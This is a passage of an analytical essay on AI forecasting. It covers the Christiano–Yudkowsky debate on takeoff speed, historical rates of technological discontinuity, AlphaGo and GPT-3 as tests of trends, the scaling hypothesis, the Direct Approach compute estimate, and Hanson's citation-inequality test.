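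Some thresholds have produced very large jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that aircraft became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts counts that flight as 351 years of progress in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean. A similar jump came with intercontinental missiles in 1957. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin.

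Grace points out that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have foreseen the second jump. The same might be true of AI. If a job requires a system to work for a whole day without a serious mistake, years of gains in speed and price could have little effect on employment until systems are that reliable. An engineer tracking error rates might foresee a change that would surprise an economist tracking employment. But the engineer would need to know which error rate mattered, which is usually a guess for a job no machine has ever done.

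### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky relies most on the example of human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. Evolution also didn't train humans separately in metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics. Brains selected for chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans could also do all three. He concludes that some mind designs become much more general with a small addition, and that AI developers may come across one whether or not evolution selected for it.

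Alexander compares the timing of human evolution with that of AI, though he rightly calls the comparison forced. About 7 million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, or 1.4% of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the history of AI, which began in the mid-1950s, is about one year. That can look alarming if taken literally, but there is no reason for the two histories to run at proportional speeds.

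*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's answer into two claims that need separate support. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for the ability to accumulate culture all along. The second is that people, unlike evolution, will continually optimise for whatever makes their AI systems more capable. The essay focuses on this cultural ability because nearly all intellectual work builds on what others have learned, and because primitive culture is easier to describe than primitive science.

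One weakness of the second claim is that companies optimise for what they can measure and sell. If the ability that eventually matters most has little commercial value in its early stages, they could neglect it, much as evolution did not select for scientific ability. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that customers already pay for, such as writing code.

The two men also disagreed about what had changed in the brain. Christiano thought humans differed from chimpanzees mostly in having larger brains with more neurons, along with the kind of adjustments that primates had been undergoing for a long time. He pointed out that brain size had been increasing unusually fast in both primates and birds, so the acceleration began well before humans. He extrapolated from the relation between brain size and intelligence among living people to put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations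 below the human average, roughly an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky thought that comparison was plainly wrong, because people with an IQ of 40 have often suffered damage and are not scaled-down versions of typical humans.

Yudkowsky argued that if brain size were enough, larger animals should have become intelligent first. Elephants' brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, and a big dinosaur could have fed a bigger brain with a smaller share of its energy. He inferred that our ancestors had better algorithms, which made extra brain tissue worth the energy it used. When Cotra pressed him, he agreed that his model did not require a major new algorithm between chimpanzees and humans, since the improvements could have come earlier and been followed by a long period of growth. That is close to Christiano's account of AI, in which the important inventions arrive while systems are still weak and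 a long, fairly predictable period of scaling follows.

AI Impacts also questions the analogy because much of what humans achieve comes from groups that share discoveries through language. The gap between the species may therefore be much larger than the gap between their individual members. If so, evolution is weaker evidence about how suddenly a single AI system might improve, and stronger evidence about what might happen when many systems begin to learn from one another.

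Scaling experiments provide modest evidence in this dispute. Christiano estimated in 2021 that the LSTM, an older kind of network, would need about three times as much compute as a transformer to model language equally well if researchers kept updating it with minor fixes. A threefold reduction is valuable, but it changes the compute required only by a constant factor and is far from a leap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that a decisive invention might show little advantage on existing tasks but scale much faster on tasks that nobody was yet measuring.

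### How often technologies jump

Christiano's claim that most technologies improve smoothly can be checked against history. AI Impacts concluded that none of the arguments it had examined justified putting the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress.

AI Impacts' later, larger survey found more discontinuities. Grace, who led the work, reports that ten events produced jumps of more than a hundred years that clearly departed from the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. She wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the true rate for technology in general should be lower. *A prior for technological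 discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found big discontinuities in 12 of them. Its author assumes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives a rate of 8%.

The base rate of large jumps also depends on whether it is measured per year or per unit of progress. In any one of AI Impacts' trends, the chance of a large, clear jump was about 0.1% per year, or 1% over a decade. The rate per unit of progress was much higher, because such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The yearly figure is a reasonable guide for a technology that is improving slowly. But AI may have to improve a great deal in a few years to reach HLMI, in which case the 14% figure is probably a better guide.

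Some critics of Christiano argue that the survey answers too narrow a question. A jump in any strategically important ability, such as hacking, persuasion, weapons design or AI research, would be enough to upset people's plans. If there were 30 such abilities, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a large jump each year, the chance of at least one jump in ten years would be 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. Real abilities tend to improve together whenever a better general model appears, so this calculation probably overstates the number of separate chances. However, one jump in a general model could affect many abilities at once.

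Grace's results give some support to Christiano's view of which trends jump. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, counting small and doubtful ones, while all other trends had an average of 0.7. Measures closer to the main purpose of a technology were smoother than measures of incidental features, as one would expect if heavy optimisation smooths progress. Grace also found that in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

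### GPT-3 and the straight line

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, seemed to many people to be a sudden advance. It could write passable essays and pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, responded to the debate by graphing the best perplexity that models had reached on Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text. By that measure GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires to call an advance a discontinuity.

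The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had two objections, which Alexander quotes. The first was that if long-run progress is a stack of S-shaped curves, as Ord suggested it might be, the trend continues only if someone finds a new method as the old one levels off. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many possible continuations. Gwern says that progress with that method had stalled, and that even in 2021 programs using it alone could not compete with human champions. Saying that AlphaGo continued the trend leaves out the invention that made this possible.

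Alexander thinks Gwern is right about this but that the point is compatible with Christiano's position, since progress can depend on inventions and still be gradual. That seems correct for the past, but the objection still weakens confidence in any long extrapolation, because the trend line doesn't show whether the next invention will arrive. A gradualist therefore has reason to worry about stalls as well as jumps.

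Gwern's second objection was that nobody could predict GPT-3's abilities from the trend line. On Penn Treebank, a model scoring 0.95 bits per character was a toy, one at 0.90 was largely useless, and one at 0.80 was useful, but nobody could have known this from the numbers beforehand. Yudkowsky added that gradualists cited the smooth progress in perplexity as evidence and then drew conclusions about capabilities. He wanted to know when AI would be able to do particular dangerous things, which the perplexity curve did not show.

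Christiano responded that he would also predict gradual change in revenue, jobs done by AI or performance on any existing benchmark, whichever Yudkowsky picked. There was already some evidence that perplexity tracked things people cared about. Google's researchers had asked people to judge whether a chatbot's replies were sensible and specific, and the ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. Arithmetic was a recognised exception, because GPT-3 could do sums that smaller models could not.

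GPT-3 seemed like a sudden advance partly because it was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. An ability that improves steadily over that range will look like a jump if nobody releases a model in between. GPT-3 was also about ten times as large as the biggest language model announced earlier the same year, Microsoft's Turing-NLG. In that sense the surprise came from OpenAI's willingness to spend, and gradualists argue that outsiders can estimate the limits on spending. Around the time of GPT-3, the largest projects cost about $100 million. At the rate training compute was then growing, a secret project costing $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much, would have been a little under four years ahead of the trend.

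### AlphaGo against time and against spending

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Yudkowsky regards AlphaGo as a clear break in the trend. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly overestimates the break, and went through the figures in September 2021.

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the number of extra stones a weaker player needs to make an even game. Programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. Elo ratings also measure differences in strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. DeepMind equated one stone with 230 points, and Christiano put the old rate of progress at about 200 points a year.

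| Progress since the best programs of 2012 | Gain in strength | Years needed at the old rate | Years taken | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 4 to 5 stones | 4 to 5 | about 4 | 0 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | about 3,200 Elo | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The version that beat Fan Hui was thus almost on schedule, and about one stone of its gain came from running on more hardware. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without studying human games, was far ahead of schedule. Christiano subtracted at least two years from its lead for extra hardware during play, and something more because self-play tends to inflate ratings. He first estimated the lead at about five years, then at seven to nine, and settled on about ten. By AI Impacts' definition, that is right at the border of a moderate discontinuity.

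Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen handicap stones as the measure of progress in Go with hindsight, because they made the past look orderly. Christiano replied that the graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky also said he could not recall anyone in the field announcing a year ahead that programs were about to beat professionals. Both points can be true, since there was a trend that would have put programs near professional level at about the right time, but most people were not using it.

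Christiano's main explanation for the jump in Go strength was money. Before DeepMind, individuals and small groups wrote Go programs, often in their spare time. DeepMind brought a large team and Google's computers. He proposed plotting strength against research spending instead of time, and expected most of the jump to disappear.

How much of the jump would disappear depends on how fast earlier spending had been growing. Suppose that strength depends only on total research spending, and that total spending on Go had been growing by 20% a year. Ten years of progress would then take 1.2^10, or about six times as much spending, which DeepMind could easily have provided. If total spending had been doubling every year, it would take 1,024 times as much, and spending alone would be a much less likely explanation. Christiano gave no figures for earlier spending, and he described his account as partly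 a prediction about what the data would show. The slower rate seems more plausible for a hobbyists' field, which supports his explanation but doesn't prove it.

If Christiano is right, AlphaGo is a poor model for HLMI, because a large company can multiply the world's spending on Go many times over but can't do that to an industry that already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research ever went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky replied, as he had about aircraft, that companies were already investing billions in software in 2015, and still only one team of about 15 people with that kind of hardware was building anything like AlphaGo.

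### The predictions of 2021

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky took credit for past surprises without saying what he expected next. Yudkowsky answered that he was most confident about the final stage, and that he and Christiano would make much the same predictions about the world before then. They did, however, make some statements that can be checked.

Christiano called Codex, OpenAI's coding model and the newest product at the time, a far better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. He guessed that its revenue would climb quickly to below $10 million a year and then double annually, while its usefulness grew smoothly. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and many programmers adopted it. If he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business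 such as coding assistants or AI companions.

Coding assistants became steadily more useful, as METR's lengthening time horizons indicate, but their revenue far exceeded Christiano's curve. Doubling annually from $10 million in 2022 gives $80 million in 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude Code, had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its public release. Someone can therefore be right about gradual improvement and still underestimate its economic effect more than tenfold. This was not a discontinuity for the industry as a whole, which already had several large sellers. Yudkowsky deserves little credit for giving a range that included this outcome, because the range was wide enough to include almost any outcome.

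Christiano was closer than Yudkowsky on investment. He expected spending on AI to keep rising fast, eventually into the trillions of dollars a year, largely in the hope of future profit. Yudkowsky thought his model nearly ruled that out, because regulation would block most of the profitable uses. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent around $400 billion on capital investment, much of it for AI. That is short of trillions, but regulation had not held investment back in the way Yudkowsky expected.

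Christiano wrongly predicted that competitors would erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia's profit margins rose instead, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Christiano's case for gradual progress assumes that rivals soon close any valuable lead, but Nvidia kept its lead for years even though every large technology company had a reason to catch up.

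World output has continued to grow by about 3% a year. This does not settle the test, because Yudkowsky had expected AI to have little effect on that rate and Christiano had not expected a four-year doubling so soon.

A few months after the main debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach, by 2025, the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both thought it unlikely, but Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard, solving five of the six problems. Because Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. Alexander's essay had suggested in advance that such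 a result should change people's views only a little, because an olympiad medal is loosely linked to the speed of takeoff.

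## The argument that scaling alone leads to general intelligence

Soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Gwern drew on it to argue in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that companies might reach general intelligence mostly by making existing kinds of network larger. If this is right, the loss curve is more than an analogy for the development of HLMI, because developers would reach HLMI by moving along it.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

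The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge, such as the transformer, training bigger networks on more varied data will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour without anyone designing it. Gwern contrasts this with a weak version, which the essay attributes to DeepMind as of 2020. In the weak version, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as if rebuilding a mammal's brain, and scale then makes each piece more powerful. Both versions require enormous computers, but the weak one also requires many further important ideas.

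The case for the strong version starts from what Gwern calls the pretraining thesis. People's writing depends on what they know and how they reason, so a model that predicts writing well enough must eventually pick up that knowledge and reasoning. Gwern describes what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and sentences start to make sense at around 2.

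After that, each gain in understanding barely changes the loss. Take the sentence "Maria lost the keys, so she had to climb in through the kitchen window." A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability needs one more bit than a model that has learned that Maria is usually a woman's name. Spread over the sentence's 71 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character. Gwern estimated that the best models were still more than 0.4 bits per character worse than people, and thought this gap contained nearly everything we call intelligence, including the ability to work out causes and keep a long story consistent.

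A network could also lower its loss by memorising. Gwern argues that this is worthwhile only while there are few examples. A table of sums grows with every new sum, whereas a procedure for addition stays the same size, so with enough varied examples the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them.

Gwern did not find the thesis convincing before GPT-3. Theorists already knew of algorithms that would solve any problem on an impossibly large computer, and next-token prediction might have been another of these. The world might not have had enough text, or networks might have used their extra capacity to memorise trivia. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it could pick up new tasks from its prompt and its loss was still following the earlier trend.

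Gwern's essay puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, a fall of nearly half, and projects a loss of 1.24 after another thousandfold increase in compute. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits and the other two are in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so the fall to GPT-3 was 25%, and the projected fall is 28%. The correction slightly helps Gwern's case, because the next thousandfold increase would reduce the loss by about the same percentage as the impressive step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The comparison is still rough, because the GPT-2 figure comes from different text and the formula used for the projection has no term for irreducible loss. Gwern acknowledged that nobody knew what abilities a further fall would bring.

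The essay compares larger networks with human brains, which look much like scaled-up primate brains. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the takeoff debate in 2021, noted that a species with ten times as many neurons has a brain about 40 times as heavy among rodents, but only about 13 times as heavy among primates. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, and the human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. These figures weaken Yudkowsky's argument that elephants should be cleverer than us if size were enough. They also suggest that primates first needed a way of building brains that made extra size worthwhile. AI researchers who accept the strong hypothesis think the transformer has already done the same for neural networks. Shulman described the biological evidence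 only as compatible with this picture.

### Four premises

The most careful reconstruction of the argument came from a sceptic. The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divided it into four premises:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, without any new ideas.
2. It could keep falling all the way to the irreducible loss.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities.
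4. Lower loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter, within the amounts of scaling that developers can afford.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three, though each is open to objection. Loss may stop falling as predicted if developers run short of good text or money. It may also level off above the true unpredictability of the text, because some patterns are too hard for the architecture to learn. Researchers cannot tell from a fitted value for the irreducible loss whether the limit comes from the text or the architecture. Nostalgebraist mentioned a suggestion by the physicists Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan that the data may be shaped like a pancake, broad in some directions and very thin in others. Models would improve steadily while they learned the broad directions and then slow down, and the abilities that matter most for HLMI might lie in the thin ones.

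A different weakness of the third premise is that much of the training text is by people who are ignorant, careless or joking, and a good predictor has to reproduce their mistakes as well as other people's insights. A model may therefore be able to do something and still not do it when asked, which is why developers have to train it further before it reliably uses what it has learned. This does not refute the premise, since predicting an expert's textbook still requires the expert's knowledge.

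Nostalgebraist disagreed mainly with the fourth premise. Even if scaling eventually led to HLMI, it might take ten times as much compute or 10^100 times as much, and nothing in the first three premises determines which. Enthusiasts relied on GPT-3 being clearly smarter than GPT-2, but Nostalgebraist thought they had measured this badly.

OpenAI tested GPT-3 by putting 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt. On most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on each task. Either prompting hid most of GPT-3's ability or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little. A writer called janus then found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation. The examples seemed to indicate the task to a model that could already translate, so an improvement in scores could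 partly reflect a better guess at the task.

Nostalgebraist also doubted reports that models learn in stages. OpenAI had described small models that answered George Washington for every American president and models of 3 billion parameters that could list the presidents in order. Nostalgebraist gave several models a dated list of presidents and looked at the probabilities they assigned to each next name. The smaller models seldom ranked the right name first but often ranked it in their top ten.

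On this view, scaling up mostly removes noise from abilities that small models already have. Larger models write for longer before they make a senseless error, but the errors are just as senseless. In nostalgebraist's example, GPT-3 summarized a Harry Potter film and had Dumbledore die, then later appear alive in the hospital wing. Nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would still make such errors, but less often.

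In a comment on the post, janus replied that making fewer mistakes can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9^100). At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Nostalgebraist answered that ordinary writing also takes many steps, yet its quality improves gradually. This is probably because a slightly odd word does not ruin a paragraph the way a wrong line can ruin a calculation, so janus's arithmetic applies best to long tasks where any mistake causes failure.

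### Which objections later models answered

Nostalgebraist expected larger models to get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but to remain weaker at this than at other things and to accomplish little with it. This prediction was wrong, as models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by early 2026 METR was measuring time horizons of many hours on software tasks.

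Nostalgebraist's description of how models improve has held up better than the forecast. METR's time horizon roughly measures how long a model can work before it goes wrong, and it has grown much as the description would suggest. The forecast was wrong because it relied on the assumption that longer stretches without a failure would be worth little.

By November 2021 nostalgebraist had added notes that withdrew some of the argument. A method called P-tuning, which trains the prompt instead of having a person write it, had brought GPT-type models level with BERT models of similar size on the disputed benchmark. This supported the view that prompting had concealed the models' ability. In early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, performance on two tasks also rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues found that the logarithm of accuracy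 on several popular tests followed a simple power law in compute when they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. That supports the fourth premise for the abilities those tests cover.

But the later successes do not show that scaling up pretraining was enough. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly equal pretraining loss but very different scores, and the olympiad models were also trained with reinforcement learning. *The Scaling Hypothesis* itself described a system that learned thousands of tasks by reinforcement, built around a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 and trained on video and images as well as text. An editor's note from October 2025 says that this is roughly what happened.

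A defender of the strong hypothesis can reply that reinforcement learning is another simple method that developers scaled up. The claim then becomes that a few general methods are enough at sufficient scale. This claim is easier to defend than the one about pretraining alone, but it makes the pretraining curve less useful as a forecast, because some of the progress comes from methods the curve does not cover.

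### The Direct Approach

The hypothesis leaves open how low the loss has to go. Matthew Barnett, whose graph of perplexities had come up in the takeoff debate, first tried to answer this by extending the trend until it reached estimates of human performance. But people are poor at guessing the next token, so a model can outperform them at it without reasoning as well as they do. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) instead considered how much text someone would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's, a method known as the Direct Approach.

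An ideal judge would know exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. The judge starts with even odds that a person wrote the text. If a person would write the next token with probability 0.20 and the model with probability 0.10, those odds double. On a logarithmic scale, the judge has gained ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of evidence that a person wrote the text. Tokens that the model is more likely to write lower the odds.

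When a person did write the text, the average gain per token is exactly the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the irreducible loss. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number of tokens the judge needs is therefore about

tokens = ln(odds required) / (L − E)

where L is the model's loss and E is the irreducible loss. Suppose the model is 0.01 nats per token above the irreducible loss and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1. Since ln 100 is 4.6, the judge needs 4.6 / 0.01 = 460 tokens, or around 350 words. Halving the excess loss to 0.005 doubles the length to 920 tokens. Chinchilla, which was about 0.25 nats above the irreducible loss on the published constants, would give itself away in about 19 tokens.

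No real reader gains evidence as quickly as the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens the judge would need by a slowdown factor. A reader who gains evidence 50 times more slowly would need about 930 tokens to identify Chinchilla.

The final step is to assume that if an expert could read a model's scientific papers from beginning to end and still not tell them from a scientist's, the model can do whatever writing such papers requires. A model can also be competent without being indistinguishable from a human. For example, a Go program that plays far better than any human is easy to tell from a human player. Because a model might transform science long before it could pass for a scientist, the method estimates an upper limit on the compute required.

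If we guess that a paper has 10,000 tokens and the slowdown factor is 50, the excess loss can be at most 4.6 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.023 nats. With the published Chinchilla constants, and with parameters and training tokens growing together, reaching that limit takes about 9 million times Chinchilla's compute, or 5 × 10^30 operations. This is about 50,000 times the 10^26 operations that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below. Barnett's central estimate was between 10^30 and 10^35 operations with 2022 algorithms.

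### How far its assumptions hold

The compute required depends heavily on the scaling law. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, reaching an excess loss of 0.023 takes about 47,000 times Chinchilla's compute instead of 9 million times. Excess loss is the distance above the loss floor, and the correction made the loss approach that floor faster. It also raised the floor, which made a fixed loss of 1.85 much harder to reach. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published an explanation of the method in 2024, put the corrected constants into Epoch's code and also got earlier dates for transformative AI.

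The slowdown factor and the required length of text are mostly guesses. Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues for estimates and averaged them, which gave 15th and 85th percentiles of roughly 10 and 290 for the slowdown, and roughly 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length. Combining the higher slowdown with the shorter length gives a permitted excess of 0.43 nats at odds of 100 to 1, and Chinchilla's excess was already lower than that. The model assigned some probability to transformative AI having already arrived, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust for the fact that it had not. When Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for the two guesses, the median date moved decades later.

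Experiments could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time, rewarding them for deciding quickly whether a person wrote it, and comparing them with the ideal judge. They also suggested applying the method to chess and Go, where it is already known how much compute programs needed to reach human level.

A harder problem is that loss measures how well a model predicts human text, while the judge may be reading text the model wrote. Suppose a model matches human writing perfectly except that it puts 1% of its probability at every step on a token no person would write there. On human text, this adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token, to its loss, the same excess as in the example above. The judge still needs about 460 tokens if a person wrote the text, but if the model wrote it, an impossible token will appear after about 100 tokens on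 average, and the judge will know at once that the writer was a model. Nostalgebraist's resurrected Dumbledore is a failure of this kind. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a related objection in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). He argued that the formula assumes a judge's confidence rises gradually to the threshold, which fails when a model is nearly perfect but has rare, obvious tells, like the misshapen hands in early AI pictures.

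Sempere also doubted that the slowdown would be constant, because readers who knew that they underreacted to evidence could correct for it, and real readers probably misread some clues. If all clues were equally strong and a reader misread three in ten, the net gain would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the ideal, a slowdown by a factor of 2.5. A reader who misread more than half of the clues would never reach the right answer, no matter how long the text was.

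The method also assumes that evidence accumulates at a steady average rate, which requires language to have stable statistics over long stretches of text. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that this is only an approximation. The assumption matters because contradictions in a long document may be thousands of tokens apart, so a model can score well when researchers measure loss on short passages and still contradict itself over the length of a paper.

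The average loss on internet text is also a weak measure of scientific ability in particular. One reader of Barnett's proposal pointed out that developers had probably already used nearly all the scientific papers they could find. Adding other text could lower the overall loss without improving scientific ability. Another reader argued that a significant new paper goes beyond all earlier papers, so a model that had matched the existing literature might only be able to restate it. Barnett replied that language models already wrote new poems and other things that were not in their training data. That is a fair answer to the objection that models merely copy, but a new poem is much easier to produce than a new experimental result.

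Sempere seems right that the method forecasts an upper limit, provided scaling laws continue to hold. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* likewise warns that its dates are not its authors' considered views. The method's more lasting contribution is to show what a small difference in loss means in ordinary terms. Near the floor, going from 0.02 to 0.01 nats doubles the length of text over which a model can pass for a person, which is a precise version of Gwern's claim about the value of the last few bits.

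### Machine learning as one analogy among several

Gwern and Barnett treated scaling as a route to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which in 2021 began mapping the main arguments about AI risk in a single probabilistic model, used scaling as one of several analogies. MTAIR wanted to know how hard it would be to make a system slightly more intelligent once it was near HLMI. If that is easy, a sudden arrival of HLMI or an intelligence explosion is more likely. Nobody can observe the answer, so the project looked at five areas where intelligence has already developed or can be studied: human evolution, human culture, the brain, the history of AI, and current machine learning.

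In the machine-learning part, MTAIR asked whether the success of systems such as GPT-3 and AlphaZero shows that intelligence is easy to improve. Yudkowsky had pointed to GPT-3 writing a small working app from a short description, although it had no built-in component for writing apps. Years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had said it was a fantasy to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. GPT-3 was evidence against this view, and its successors have been stronger evidence.

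MTAIR combined the areas with a naive Bayes classifier. For each claim, someone estimates how probable the claim would be if intelligence were easy to improve and how probable it would be if intelligence were hard to improve. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio, and the classifier multiplies the starting odds by all the ratios. This method usefully separates confidence in a claim from the claim's relevance. A neuroscientist may be sure that the cortex has a uniform structure but have no idea how relevant that is to HLMI.

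The following illustration uses invented numbers and starts from even odds.

| Claim | Probability if improvement is easy | Probability if it is hard | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models reliably become more capable | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| The "bitter lesson" is true | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Citations in machine learning are no more concentrated than elsewhere | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |

Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 2.67 to 1, or a 73% chance that improvement is easy.

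The classifier is called naive because it assumes that the claims are independent once the answer is known, which is not true here. The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human expertise. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* gives his example of computer chess, where brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs built around chess knowledge. Chess search is separate evidence from the success of language models, but Sutton also relied on the success of neural networks in speech, vision and Go, and people cite much the same successes as evidence for scaling. MTAIR placed the bitter lesson under the history of AI and the scaling results under machine learning, so the classifier could count the same evidence twice.

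Suppose that someone who already knows about the scaling results would give the bitter lesson a 95% probability of being true if improvement is easy and 90% if it is hard. The bitter lesson's likelihood ratio then falls from 2 to 1.06, and the final probability falls from 73% to 58%. Most of the apparent support came from counting one set of results twice. The error grows with the number of overlapping claims. Counting the same evidence four times, with a ratio of 2 each time, would turn even odds into 16 to 1.

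The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised another difficulty when MTAIR published this part of its model. He asked whether "machine learning" meant today's algorithms, the algorithms that will one day produce HLMI, or all of them. Someone who thinks the crucial insight has already happened will expect today's systems to improve easily, while someone who thinks it is still missing will regard them as a dead end and may expect very rapid progress once a researcher finds it. Byrnes, who leaned towards the second view, noted that both have reason to expect a fast takeoff. Poor results from scaling would therefore be weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than the classifier implies, because the second person predicted them.

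"Easy" is also ambiguous, because lowering the loss by scaling takes enormous amounts of compute but no new ideas. Ord and Gwern agree about the scaling curve, but Ord calls the returns poor because of the compute required, while Gwern calls scaling a blessing because it needs no new ideas. Whether HLMI will be easy to improve depends on whether compute or ideas are scarce when it arrives.

### Hanson's citation test

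The third claim in the table comes from Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about AI since 2008. Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to spread across many systems and companies. He thinks one team could get far ahead only if progress came in unusually large lumps. Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as an example of such a lump. Hanson replied that one large advance is weak evidence of the usual size of advances. He compared it to one severe earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's view of earthquakes in general, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

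In 2018 Robin Hanson proposed a test of how lumpy a field's progress is. Papers that report larger advances should receive more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations. An earlier study had found that nearly all disciplines have the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would too. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he concluded that academic progress is not lumpy in any field by this measure, and he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

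Citations in computer science were already very unequal before deep learning. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) reports that the most cited 7% of journal articles received more than half of all citations and that 21% received none. Inequality has since increased. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured citation inequality across 7.2 million computer-science papers using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper receives them all. The coefficient was flat until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. If citations follow the lognormal curve that Hanson had in mind, the top 1% of papers' share of citations rose from about 13% to about 19%.

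That is a substantial change, and it goes against Hanson's expectation. But Lu and colleagues compared computer science with its own past, while Hanson's test compares machine learning with other fields. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) comes closer to that comparison. In every discipline it examined, citations were distributed more unequally among papers that used AI than among other papers, with about 20% of the AI papers receiving 80% of the citations. But these AI papers mostly applied AI to other sciences and were not research on machine learning. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that computer vision had the greatest academic impact of five subfields, but Hanson's test deliberately removes differences in average citations.

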